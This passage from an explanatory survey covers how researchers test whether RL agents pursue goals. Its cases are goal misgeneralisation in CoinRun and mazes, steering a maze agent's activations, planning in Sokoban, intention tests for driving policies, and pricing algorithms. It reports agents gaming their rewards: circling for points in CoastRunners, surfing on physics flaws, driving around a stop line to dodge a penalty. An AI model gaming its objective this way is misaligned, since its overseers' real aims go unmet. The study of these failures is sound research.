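Researchers have tried the scoring methods mostly on toy problems. The comparison of agent and device descriptions has come closest to real games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system in new conditions competently pursues a goal other than the one its training was supposed to instil. Langosco and colleagues say that it occurs if a policy earns little reward in the new conditions and a goal still predicts its moves better than a device description does. They checked this definition with scripted paths on a 20-by-20 grid. The table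 gives negative log likelihoods, where lower is better.

| Scripted path | Agent | Device |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to a goal that has stayed in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 |
| Shortest route to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 |
| Random moves, unless the path meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 |
| Shortest route to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |

The probability of being an agent is 0.07 for the memorised route and 0.9999 for the others, so the method can distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. But Langosco and colleagues didn't compute it for the agents they trained on games. They explain that choosing a useful range of candidate goals is hard and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. The evidence from trained agents therefore comes from changing the levels, editing the networks and, in one case, making a supposedly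 useful step unnecessary.

### Coins, cheese and keys

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still coped with the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

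This behaviour fits more than one goal, including going right and reaching the wall. To distinguish between these two, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to those estimates. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

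The agent missed the coin slightly less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, but not necessarily because the coin attracted it. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same game, found a 3.63% advantage in an agent trained the standard way and suggests that avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck could be enough to explain the advantage.

More varied training largely removes the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The 2023 paper describes an agent that learned to go for the coin after further training in the altered levels, even though it received no reward information there.

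Langosco and colleagues got a similar result in mazes. An agent controlling a mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Letting the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

In another maze experiment, the agent trained on a yellow line placed at random, so it could not use location to find its goal. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. This counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, since seeking yellow objects would have worked equally well in training. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeats the choice in simpler mazes and notes that even an agent moving at random usually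 reaches one of the objects before time runs out. It therefore reports the agents' capabilities alongside their preferences.

The most relevant game for instrumental behaviour is Keys and Chests. Opening a chest earns a reward and uses up a key, while collecting a key earns nothing by itself. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. Only half the keys were now useful, but the agent took detours to collect them all before opening the last chest, which delayed the reward. It sometimes spent the rest of a round trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

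When keys were scarce, collecting every key was an effective way to open chests. Collecting a key is also easier to learn than opening a chest, because it happens sooner and more often. The agent seems to have learned to collect keys for their own sake, and nothing in its training discouraged this.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used a similar game, in which the two goals lead to much the same behaviour in levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, but mostly to different behaviour in levels with 10 keys and 3 chests. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels still produced goal misgeneralisation in its experiments. Training that concentrated on levels with high regret, where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score, was more robust. This makes sense because rare levels in which the wrong goal does badly hardly affect the average score, but their large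 shortfalls lead regret-based training to concentrate on them.

### Redirecting the maze agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internal workings of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right of the maze. Mini and colleagues tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the top right corner diverged. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so this version hadn't simply learned to ignore cheese.

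Whether the agent went to the cheese depended on the maze. A statistical model using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would get the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the agent's choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. That distance ignores walls, so it should not affect an agent that considers only the length of the walk. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent pursued several goals, and that seeing cheese nearby activated one of them.

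About halfway through the network, they found 11 channels (out of 128) that tracked the location of the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. They replaced these grids with grids from other mazes. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% if the cheese was in the same place.

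The researchers could also redirect the agent by changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at that point in the network. When they raised the value corresponding to a chosen square in one channel, the agent often went to that square instead of to the cheese. To measure this effect, they removed the cheese and calculated the average probability per step that the agent would follow the route to the chosen square. It was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked even better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese.

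The edits show that the agent wasn't replaying memorised moves, because it found its way to squares it would not otherwise have visited. They don't clearly show that the researchers changed its goal, because an edit of this kind could make the network register cheese where there is none while leaving its goal of reaching cheese unchanged. In the reverse case, Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the activity the cheese normally caused often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network.

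The same study suggests a way to calculate a MEG score for a trained game agent. Mini and colleagues worked out the agent's probability of moving in each direction from every open square of a maze. The agent has no memory, so these probabilities completely describe its behaviour in that maze. A maze has at most 625 squares, which should be small enough for the algorithm published by MacDermott and colleagues, who also provide a notebook for trying it on other small tasks. An investigator could score the same agent for reaching the cheese and for reaching the corner. The comparison would be informative only in mazes where the routes to the two split, because both goals predict the same moves until then.

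### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a warehouse worker pushes boxes onto targets. The worker can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Several groups have studied a network called DRC that plays a version with four boxes on an 8-by-8 board. Its training is model-free, so nobody gave it a model of the game or a procedure for searching through moves. But it is recurrent, so it carries information from one step to the next and can keep working on a problem.

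*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) and *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) both looked for plans in the network's activations. Both teams trained probes (simple classifiers) to predict, for each square of the board, which way the agent would next push a box off it. The predictions form chains of arrows that usually lead from boxes to targets. In Taufeeque and colleagues' tests, the probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

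A network could contain this information without using it, so Bush and colleagues edited the activations. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box by a short or long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. They then added the pattern for "never go here" to the short route and the pattern for the right direction to the start of the long one. The agent then walked the long route in 90% to 99% of cases and pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81%, depending on which of the network's three layers they edited. Random patterns of similar size worked in only 4% to 34% of cases.

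Taufeeque and colleagues made similar edits in harder levels. The edits tended to fail if they would have got a box stuck in an obvious way. When the researchers forced the network onto a worse plan and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better one and followed it. This is the persistence that Lee and McShea look for, except that the researchers disturbed the plan instead of the player's position.

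The studies differ on whether the network also searches, meaning it compares several plans. Bush and colleagues saw it plan a route, then switch to a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked. They take this as a sign that it evaluates plans. Taufeeque and colleagues could not find any representation of how good each plan was. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate complete plans and choose the one with the highest value.

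A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), traces the process through the network's weights and explains how both observations could be right. The network extends routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces a negative value that travels back along the route and erases its last few steps, so another route can take over. If two routes conflict, the more strongly active one suppresses the other. The network can therefore abandon a bad plan without scoring it.

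The researchers tested this account by repeatedly erasing what the network had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 channels that hold routes reduced the share of levels the network solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still caused a 41.3% drop, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels. The researchers also found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks they trained separately.

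### Does pacing buy time?

At the start of a level, the Sokoban agent sometimes walks in a small loop and returns to where it began without touching a box, even though each step lowers its score by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) suspected that this pacing gave the network time to finish its plan before making a move it couldn't undo. They recorded 13,702 of these cycles in levels of medium difficulty, and most began within the first five steps.

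The researchers tested this idea by giving the network extra time without pacing. In a "thinking step", the network processes the same board again, but the game ignores the move it chooses. Six thinking steps at the start of each level eliminated about 75% of the early cycles. In another test, when the agent was about to begin a cycle, the researchers replaced the cycle with an equal number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent's moves over at least the next 30 steps were the same as they would have been after pacing. The walking itself therefore seems to have mattered much less than the time it took.

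This test follows the same logic as the test of the cleaning robot with an unlimited battery, and it leaves open the same alternative explanation. The network might pace by reflex whenever its plan is incomplete, just as a robot might dock by reflex whenever its gauge is low. Thinking steps would complete the plan and so remove the trigger for pacing, even if nothing in the network represented the benefits of waiting.

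A simple reflex, such as pacing at the start of every level, is less plausible, because the agent paced mainly when its plan was poor. The researchers compared plans from when the agent was about to pace with plans at the same time step in other rounds. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 100, the plans scored about 51 before pacing and 68 in the other rounds. They then improved by 0.96 points a step while the agent paced, compared with 0.60 otherwise.

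Giving the network six extra thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. In the levels it could solve only with the extra time, it otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

Finally, the researchers retrained the network with an option to stand still. They kept the penalty for moving at 0.1 and varied the penalty for standing still from 0.1 down to 0.05. The lower this penalty was, the more the agent stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total time it spent on the two stayed about the same. This is good evidence that training produced the walking in circles because it passed time, but it doesn't show whether the frozen network was doing more than following a well-adapted reflex.

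### Forts, ramps and a burning boat

Hide-and-seek produced a longer series of instrumental steps. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams in a simulated physical world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders got +1 at each moment when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the reverse. The hiders also had some time to prepare while the seekers couldn't move. Nobody received a reward for touching an object. The teams went through six stages:

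1. The seekers chased and the hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders moved boxes together to build forts and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to get over the walls.
4. About 10 million rounds later, the hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before building.
5. After 380 million rounds in total, the seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto it and "surfed" it to the fort.
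6. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their fort.

Agents could surf because the simulation let them push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and held on to it could move the box too. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had expected the agents to build forts but not to surf. OpenAI wrote in its post on the experiment that it hadn't known the environment supported some of the strategies. Agents also exploited other small errors in the physics, and some hiders ran away from the play area behind a shield of boxes.

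Each new strategy changed what the other team's actions could achieve, and the other team changed its behaviour in response. The training loop therefore passes an informal adaptation test several times. The experiment provides less evidence about the frozen policies. To test whether a trained hider builds forts in order to stay out of sight, an experimenter could make the boxes transparent and give the hider a chance to detect the change.

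Baker and colleagues retrained their hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks. On three of them, the agents learned faster and performed better than agents without hide-and-seek experience. But on the task of building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch and did no better in the end. This suggests that fort-building was tied to the situation in which the agents had learned it, as a habit might be. The evidence isn't strong, because the researchers reset the last layer of the network before retraining and may have erased part of the skill.

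The best-known exploit in a game comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, repeatedly caught fire and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more than human players on average.

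Google DeepMind (2020) explains that the points for targets acted as a shaping reward, an extra reward that makes a task easier to learn. Such a reward can change which policy is best unless it has a form called potential-based. Ignoring discounting, a potential-based reward could add a point for every metre the boat advances along the course and subtract one for every metre it goes back, so a boat that went in a circle would gain nothing. The points for targets were not potential-based, and circling was the best policy for the reward the agent received.

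The boat agent earned a high reward while failing at what its makers wanted, whereas the CoinRun agent earned little reward in the altered levels because it was competently doing something else. Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction between a badly specified reward, as in the boat's case, and goal misgeneralisation, as in CoinRun.

| Behaviour | Helps to earn the trained reward? | Most likely explanation |
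|---|---|---|
| Going past the coin | No | A different goal, or a fixed rule |
| Collecting surplus keys | No | A different goal that used to be a means |
| Pacing in Sokoban | Yes | A means that serves the designed objective |
| Building forts | Yes | An intended means |
| Surfing on boxes | Yes | An unintended means |
| Circling in the lagoon | Yes | An unintended means |

Pacing is hard to classify because nobody planned it. But it helps solve the puzzle, as the builders wanted, so unlike circling, it doesn't go beyond the designed objective. Surfing is a milder exploit than circling because the seekers still find the hiders, which is the point of the game, although they use a flaw in the simulation to do it.

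### Habits and shortcuts

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that happened to coincide with the right answer in training and that a network comes to rely on. Langosco and colleagues compare their results to shortcuts in other kinds of network. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so moving right worked as well as looking for the coin and was probably easier to learn. Someone could reasonably argue that this shortcut fully explains the agent's behaviour, and that describing the agent as having a wrong goal adds nothing.

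The correlation explains how the behaviour arose, but not whether the agent learned a fixed response, such as moving right and jumping when something is in the way, or a destination that it will find new ways to reach. CoinRun provides little evidence for a destination, because moving right is both the supposed goal and almost the only action needed to reach it. A fixed response would also take the agent through the permeable wall.

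The mazes provide better evidence. An agent often has to move down or left before it can reach the top right corner of an unfamiliar maze, and the turns it should take depend on the layout, so a fixed preference for one direction would not get it there. Collecting every key in a new maze requires the same kind of flexibility.

In the largest study of the question so far, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained some of the agents on a second object. They tested every agent with all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, 100 times per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

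For 108 of these agents, they checked whether the choices were consistent. They gave each object a score for each agent, much as chess players are rated, and used the scores to predict the agent's choices in pairs of objects they had left out of the calculation. In 89.7% of those pairs, the agent more often reached the object with the higher score. The training did not require consistent choices, since the agents had learned to find one object at a time.

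Consistent preferences rule out erratic behaviour, but an agent that has them may still be using shortcuts rather than pursuing goals. If an agent is drawn to crosses by a fixed amount and to red things by a smaller amount, adding up these attractions gives a consistent ranking. Brown and Young's method for predicting the preferences works in much the same way. It tracks a few hidden quantities as they change during training, an idea they took partly from psychologists' models of how animals learn associations.

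They also found that shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had favoured colour, preferring a yellow gem to a red line. The particular objects may explain the difference, since the influence varied from one shape or colour to another and was strongest for the cross shape and weakest for the colour black. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second object didn't have. If the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could significantly change the final preferences. An investigator who knew only the most recent reward could therefore easily mispredict what an agent would do in a new maze.

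An experimenter could test whether a CoinRun agent is trying to reach the right-hand end of the level or moves right as a fixed response by building levels in which the only way to the end starts with a long walk to the left. An agent that just moves right would get stuck. The experimenter would first have to check, in other levels, that the agent could walk left when it needed to, because an agent that had never learned how might also get stuck. A devaluation test would help too, if the agent could learn separately that the end of the level had become worthless.

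Keys and Chests would allow an even clearer test, because the experimenter could remove all the chests. An agent that pursued keys only to open chests should then stop collecting them, provided it had learned in other levels that chests could be missing. If it kept collecting keys, the experimenter could block its usual path to a key, as with the robot's path to the charger, to find out whether it had a fixed response or had come to pursue keys for their own sake.

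## Simulated collisions as a test of driving policies

After a car has hit someone, an engineer can rebuild the scene in a simulator, change it, and compare the car's policy with other policies it could have used. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) used this comparison in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* to test whether a car's policy acted towards hitting a pedestrian. They wanted to distinguish intended harm from negligent design and from genuine accidents.

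### Scope of agency and the intention-quotient

The test starts with an MDP of the scene. For any moment in it, a computer calculates three probabilities of a collision. P_max is the probability under the policy most likely to cause one, P_min the probability under the policy least likely to, and P the probability under the car's own policy. The scope of agency is how much difference the car's choices could make:

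scope of agency = P_max − P_min

The intention-quotient is where the car's own policy lies between the two extremes:

intention-quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The most careful policy would hit them with probability 0.05, a policy trying to hit them would succeed with probability 0.85, and the car's own policy would hit them with probability 0.30. The scope is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80, and the quotient is (0.30 − 0.05)/0.80, or about 0.31. Cano Córdoba and colleagues treat a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intent and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, as long as the scope averages at least 0.5. This car's result is therefore inconclusive, even though the car is six times as likely to hit the pedestrian as the most careful policy.

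The score for a whole drive is an average of the quotients that gives more weight to moments with a larger scope. If the same car later has a quotient of 0.9 when its scope is only 0.1, the weighted average is 0.38, while a simple average would be about 0.61. The weighting makes sense because the motion of a car that is already skidding is weak evidence about its policy.

### A parked truck and three drivers

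The case study takes place on a 60-metre street with a crosswalk. A parked truck hides the pedestrian from the car, and part of the road is slippery, so braking sometimes has no effect. The car can accelerate, brake or coast, and its top speed is 5 metres per second. The pedestrian moves partly at random but prefers to use the crosswalk and keep out of the car's way. The researchers excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because a car that stays safe by never moving is useless.

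The driving agents and the recorded collision were written by hand (Cano Córdoba, 2025, *Towards Responsible AI*). One driver heads for the end of the street but hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance. A second, reckless driver ignores the pedestrian completely, and a third is cautious.

In the recorded collision, the opportunistic driver had a quotient of 0.73, just below the threshold. The low scope, 0.18, was a bigger problem. With the truck in the way and the road slippery, no policy could have changed the probability of a collision much, so the recording was weak evidence about any driver.

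The researchers therefore generated counterfactual scenarios, variations on what happened. The car and the pedestrian moved as they had in the recording. However, the slippery patch could be longer, shorter or less slippery, the pedestrian could be more or less cautious, and the truck could be missing. They drew these variations at random, five at a time, until they had enough evidence or reached 100 scenarios. For the opportunistic driver, the average scope rose to 0.33 with five variations and 0.50 with twenty.

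| Driver | Scenarios analysed | Intention-quotient | Scope of agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intent |
| Reckless | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Inconclusive |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intent |

Two of the scopes are close to 0.5 because the researchers stopped adding scenarios once the average reached that threshold. The quotients for the same two drivers are far from their thresholds, so slightly different thresholds would not have changed the verdicts.

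The verdicts match how the researchers designed the drivers, which is encouraging but only a minimal check. For a more thorough one, Cano Córdoba suggests comparing the scores with people's impressions of what each driver intended. The published definition of a collision also seems to contain a misprint. It requires the car and the pedestrian to be within 5 metres of each other along the street *or* across it, so a car at the far end of the street could count as colliding with the pedestrian. Even with "and", the definition would count misses of several metres as collisions.

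### Likely to hit, but not aiming

The choice of alternative policies can decide the verdict. In the example of the pedestrian stepping off the kerb, someone might argue that the most careful policy is unreasonably slow. If excluding such slow policies raises P_min from 0.05 to 0.25, the car's quotient falls from 0.31 to 0.08. That counts as evidence against intent, although the car's driving hasn't changed. A manufacturer and an injured pedestrian's lawyer would probably disagree about which policies are reasonable. They could also disagree about the model of the scene, since all three probabilities depend on how it represents the pedestrian and the road.

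A policy can also be close to the best way of causing an event without aiming at it. Suppose a taxi is running late and drives as fast as it can. If a pedestrian steps out right in front of it, driving fast may be the surest way to hit them, so the taxi could get a quotient near 1 even if its policy ignores pedestrians. To check, an engineer could delay the pedestrian so that the taxi would have to slow down or swerve to hit them. A policy that aimed at the pedestrian would do so, while the late taxi would drive past. The case study included no such variations because it kept the recorded movements. Its reckless driver got a middling quotient, as Cano Córdoba expects of negligent systems, but the same driver could have scored much higher in a different scene.

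Low quotients have the same weakness. Cano Córdoba proves that a policy's quotient for avoiding an event is 1 minus its quotient for causing it, so the cautious driver scores 0.86 for avoiding the pedestrian. A car that drove slowly because of a faulty speed sensor could score as high.

The test also ignores what the car "believes". Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car that misreads 30 on speed signs as 80. The test would find evidence of intentional speeding, but only in slow zones, although the car is trying to drive at the limit. Cano Córdoba defends this verdict because the behaviour is systematic and just as dangerous to other road users. That is reasonable when assigning responsibility, but the difference matters for predicting behaviour, because correcting the sign reader would stop this car from speeding but would not stop a car that was speeding on purpose.

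### Driving software in 2026

Some driving software consists of separate modules that detect road users, predict their movements and plan a path. An end-to-end network instead converts sensor data into actions or a planned path, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Vision-language-action models add a large model pretrained on images and text. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, for example, feeds four camera views into a vision-language model and uses another network to turn the result into a path.

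Commercial systems can combine these designs with a separate safety check, as Waymo's does. PlusAI (2026) describes similar software for driverless trucks, in which a learned planner proposes several paths and a safety layer checks them for collisions before the truck follows one. The planner alone could have a high intention-quotient for collisions even if the whole truck has a low one.

A separate planning module is the easiest to test. It typically receives a short list of objects and lanes, which an engineer could represent in an MDP. If it minimises a cost function that someone wrote down, the engineer can read what it is meant to value from that function. But the result would apply only to the planner, and its quotient would explain little if the car hit a pedestrian because the detection module missed them.

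For an end-to-end network, the engineer needs a simulator that produces realistic camera images. The probabilities can't be calculated exactly because there are too many possible images, so Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggest estimating them from repeated simulations. Finding P_max and P_min would still be difficult. The engineer could train one network to hit the pedestrian and another to avoid them, but if either trained badly, the scope would be too small, and the tested policy's quotient could be above 1 or below 0. A MEG score would require a similar simulator.

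Adaptation tests are simpler to set up. An experimenter can weaken the simulated brakes, for instance, though testing the training loop as well would mean retraining the network. The experimenter might also describe the change in words to a vision-language-action model, but this may not work well, since *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that such models in robotics are largely insensitive to changes in their language input.

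Outside researchers can test models whose weights are public, including Alpamayo 1.5, and can train their own drivers in open simulators. To test a robotaxi company's driver, they would need its current policy and a simulator that reproduces its sensors. To retrain it, they would also need the training loop. The company has all of these. Published cases of outsiders running any of the three tests on a commercial driver are hard to find. As with MEG, recordings alone, such as those available to crash investigators, are not enough to run the tests.

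### Imitating the wrong thing

Most driving policies that use cameras learn by imitating recorded human driving, according to *Argus* (2026). Training rewards the policy for matching what the human did, regardless of why. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) called the resulting problem "causal misidentification", in which a policy learns to respond to something that accompanies the expert's action instead of to what causes it.

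A policy is especially likely to rely on the expert's previous action. A driver who is accelerating now was probably accelerating a tenth of a second ago, so a policy that repeats its last action will match the recordings nearly all the time. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) named this the copycat problem. In the related inertia problem, a policy that receives the car's speed learns that stopped cars stay stopped, and may fail to start moving again after a stop.

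The best recent measurements come from drones. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes imitation policies whose typical error on recorded expert flights was 0.02 to 0.04 metres per second, yet none of the 60 missions they flew succeeded. The researchers replaced one input at a time with the same input from a different moment and found that the policies were copying the last command. Without that command, the policies copied the drone's measured velocity instead. The usual remedy is to let the policies fly and add the expert's corrections to the training data, but this did not remove the shortcut on the expert's recordings. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* still describes this family of problems as a hazard, because nobody has shown that a fix for one form works for another.

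A copycat car could do badly on the collision test without aiming at pedestrians. If it was rolling forward when a pedestrian stepped out, it might repeat its last action and keep rolling, so its quotient would be high wherever steady driving led to a collision. Swapping its inputs could reveal the cause. If changing the last action altered the car's path but moving the pedestrian did not, the car would be neither aiming at the pedestrian nor avoiding them.

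A driving system can score well on a benchmark without seeing the current traffic. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a driving network's camera images with stored information from earlier drives at the same place. The network still received its own speed, acceleration and route command. It scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, a popular benchmark, compared with 93.7 for the version with cameras and 72.9 for one with neither cameras nor memories. They found that it often stopped at crosswalks because the car was already braking when the test began. Its score fell much more on benchmarks where the car's actions affected what happened next. This shows that NAVSIM hardly tests reactions to traffic, though the version with cameras may well react to it.

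*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured those reactions more directly by editing a pedestrian out of real street images and comparing the paths that six publicly released policies planned with and without the pedestrian. In 787 cases, the path planned without the pedestrian would have brought the car within a metre of where the pedestrian actually went. With the pedestrian in the image, the policy moved the path substantially away from the pedestrian in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). In only 4% to 23% of scenes, removing the pedestrian changed the plan more than darkening the image did.

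One of the six policies, SimLingo, moved towards the pedestrian in 32 cases and away in 13. Yang and colleagues partly attribute this to the switch to real images, since SimLingo had trained entirely in simulation. A test that looked only for movement towards pedestrians might therefore wrongly suggest a sinister goal. Another, DiffusionDrive, planned to drive only about half as far as the human driver had, which can prevent collisions even if the policy doesn't react to pedestrians.

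These results probably understate how well the policies would avoid people on a real road. Yang and colleagues looked at single plans covering 2.5 seconds, whereas a moving car keeps replanning. The car that recorded the images was mostly standing still, so the researchers often gave the policies a false speed of 4 or 8 metres per second. Still, erasing the pedestrian is a useful addition to the collision test, because if a policy would have taken the same path with nobody there, hitting the pedestrian was a side effect.

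### Behaviour that emerges from self-play

In self-play, copies of one policy drive among each other in a simulator and learn from rewards rather than by copying humans. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy this way for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. The reward included terms for reaching destinations, avoiding collisions, keeping to the road and lane, driving comfortably, making progress and obeying red lights. In a simulation set up for safe driving, the policy averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents.

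The reward function did not reward merging or taking detours, yet the cars learned to take turns merging into a single lane and to turn around to avoid an accident. When the researchers put an obstruction 156 metres ahead, the frozen policy chose another route. It also sometimes circled the block or made a three-point turn, depending on what a nearby car did. These manoeuvres are intended means, like the cleaning robot's trips to its dock.

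The detours probably required less planning than they seem to. The policy received the remaining road distance to its destination from various points on nearby lanes, which would help it find another route. Cars also lost a little reward at each time step unless they were standing still, so some of their "emergent" patience at junctions came from the reward.

The same experiment included something close to a devaluation test. During training, each car had its own set of reward weights, which the policy received as input. Lowering the weight on red lights made the frozen policy more likely to run them to achieve its other goals, so its behaviour depended on how much each outcome was worth. But the policy had trained with many different weights, so it may have learned a driving style for each setting, without working out the consequences of the change.

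In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained smaller networks in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia. These did worse on benchmarks, but the researchers examined their behaviour in more detail. The reward had no term for giving way to pedestrians, but the policy stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk and gave way to 85% of those already crossing, mostly by driving behind them. Avoiding collisions could explain giving way to people who are crossing, but it less easily explains stopping for someone standing still.

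The cars didn't learn the local priority rules. In 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one at a stop line, there were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. When Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one encounter. An observer who saw a car wait at a stop line might think it was obeying the line, but it was only responding to the other car.

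Such private conventions are a problem in traffic with people. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used a simple reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. The resulting policy could be aggressive and squeeze through narrow gaps. Keeping it close to a policy that had imitated 30 minutes of human driving cut its at-fault collisions with replayed human traffic from 2.1% to 0.7%. It also became more likely to wait for others to pass. Self-play is also moving towards real vehicles. *Argus* transfers it to real camera images, and PlusAI says it uses self-play to prepare its truck software for difficult encounters.

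Sisask and colleagues also found a clear candidate for an unintended means of avoiding a penalty. Their simulator penalised a car for crossing a stop line while the light was red, but the line covered only the lanes entering the junction. Some cars drove into the oncoming lane, went around the end of the line and ran the red light without a penalty. The researchers watched recordings of 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16% of them to this manoeuvre. Most of the others happened because the benchmark defined a violation differently from the training simulator.

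Going around the line increased the cars' training reward but defeated the purpose of the rule, much as circling the lagoon did in the boat race. Sisask and colleagues identified the trick by watching the cars, so there could be another explanation, such as a habit of overtaking queues at junctions. They propose an extra penalty for driving through a junction on red. If retraining with that penalty stopped the detours at red lights but the cars still overtook elsewhere, that would be good evidence that they had been using the oncoming lane to avoid the original penalty.

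## Pricing and trading algorithms in simulated markets

Pricing algorithms have to adapt to other sellers, much as a driving policy in self-play has to adapt to other drivers. Economists study this by letting two learning algorithms, each rewarded with its own profit, set prices in a simulated market over hundreds of thousands of periods. The algorithms often end up charging more than the competitive price, and economists can test whether they do so as a means to later profit.

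### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 each to supply. In every period, both choose a price from a list of 15 at the same moment, and a formula determines how many customers buy from each seller and how many buy nothing. With 10,000 potential customers, the formula gives these profits per period:

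| Prices | Profit of seller A | Profit of seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 2,230 | 2,230 |
| Both charge 1.78 | 3,230 | 3,230 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 3,375 | 3,375 |
| A charges 1.60 and B charges 1.78 | 3,553 | 2,248 |

The competitive price, about 1.47 here, is the one at which neither seller could earn more in a given period by changing only its own price. The monopoly price, about 1.92, gives the two sellers the highest combined profit. Both sellers earn much more at 1.78 than at 1.47, but at 1.78 either could earn an extra 323 for one period by dropping its price to 1.60.

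The profit-gain index shows where the sellers' profits lie between these two benchmarks:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 under full competition and 1 when the sellers earn as much as a monopolist would. If both sellers charge 1.78, Δ is (3,230 − 2,230) / (3,375 − 2,230), or 0.87.

The algorithms use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates. Each algorithm remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so it can find itself in 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For each situation it has an estimate of the long-run profit from each of its 15 possible prices, which makes 3,375 estimates. After every period it updates one of them:

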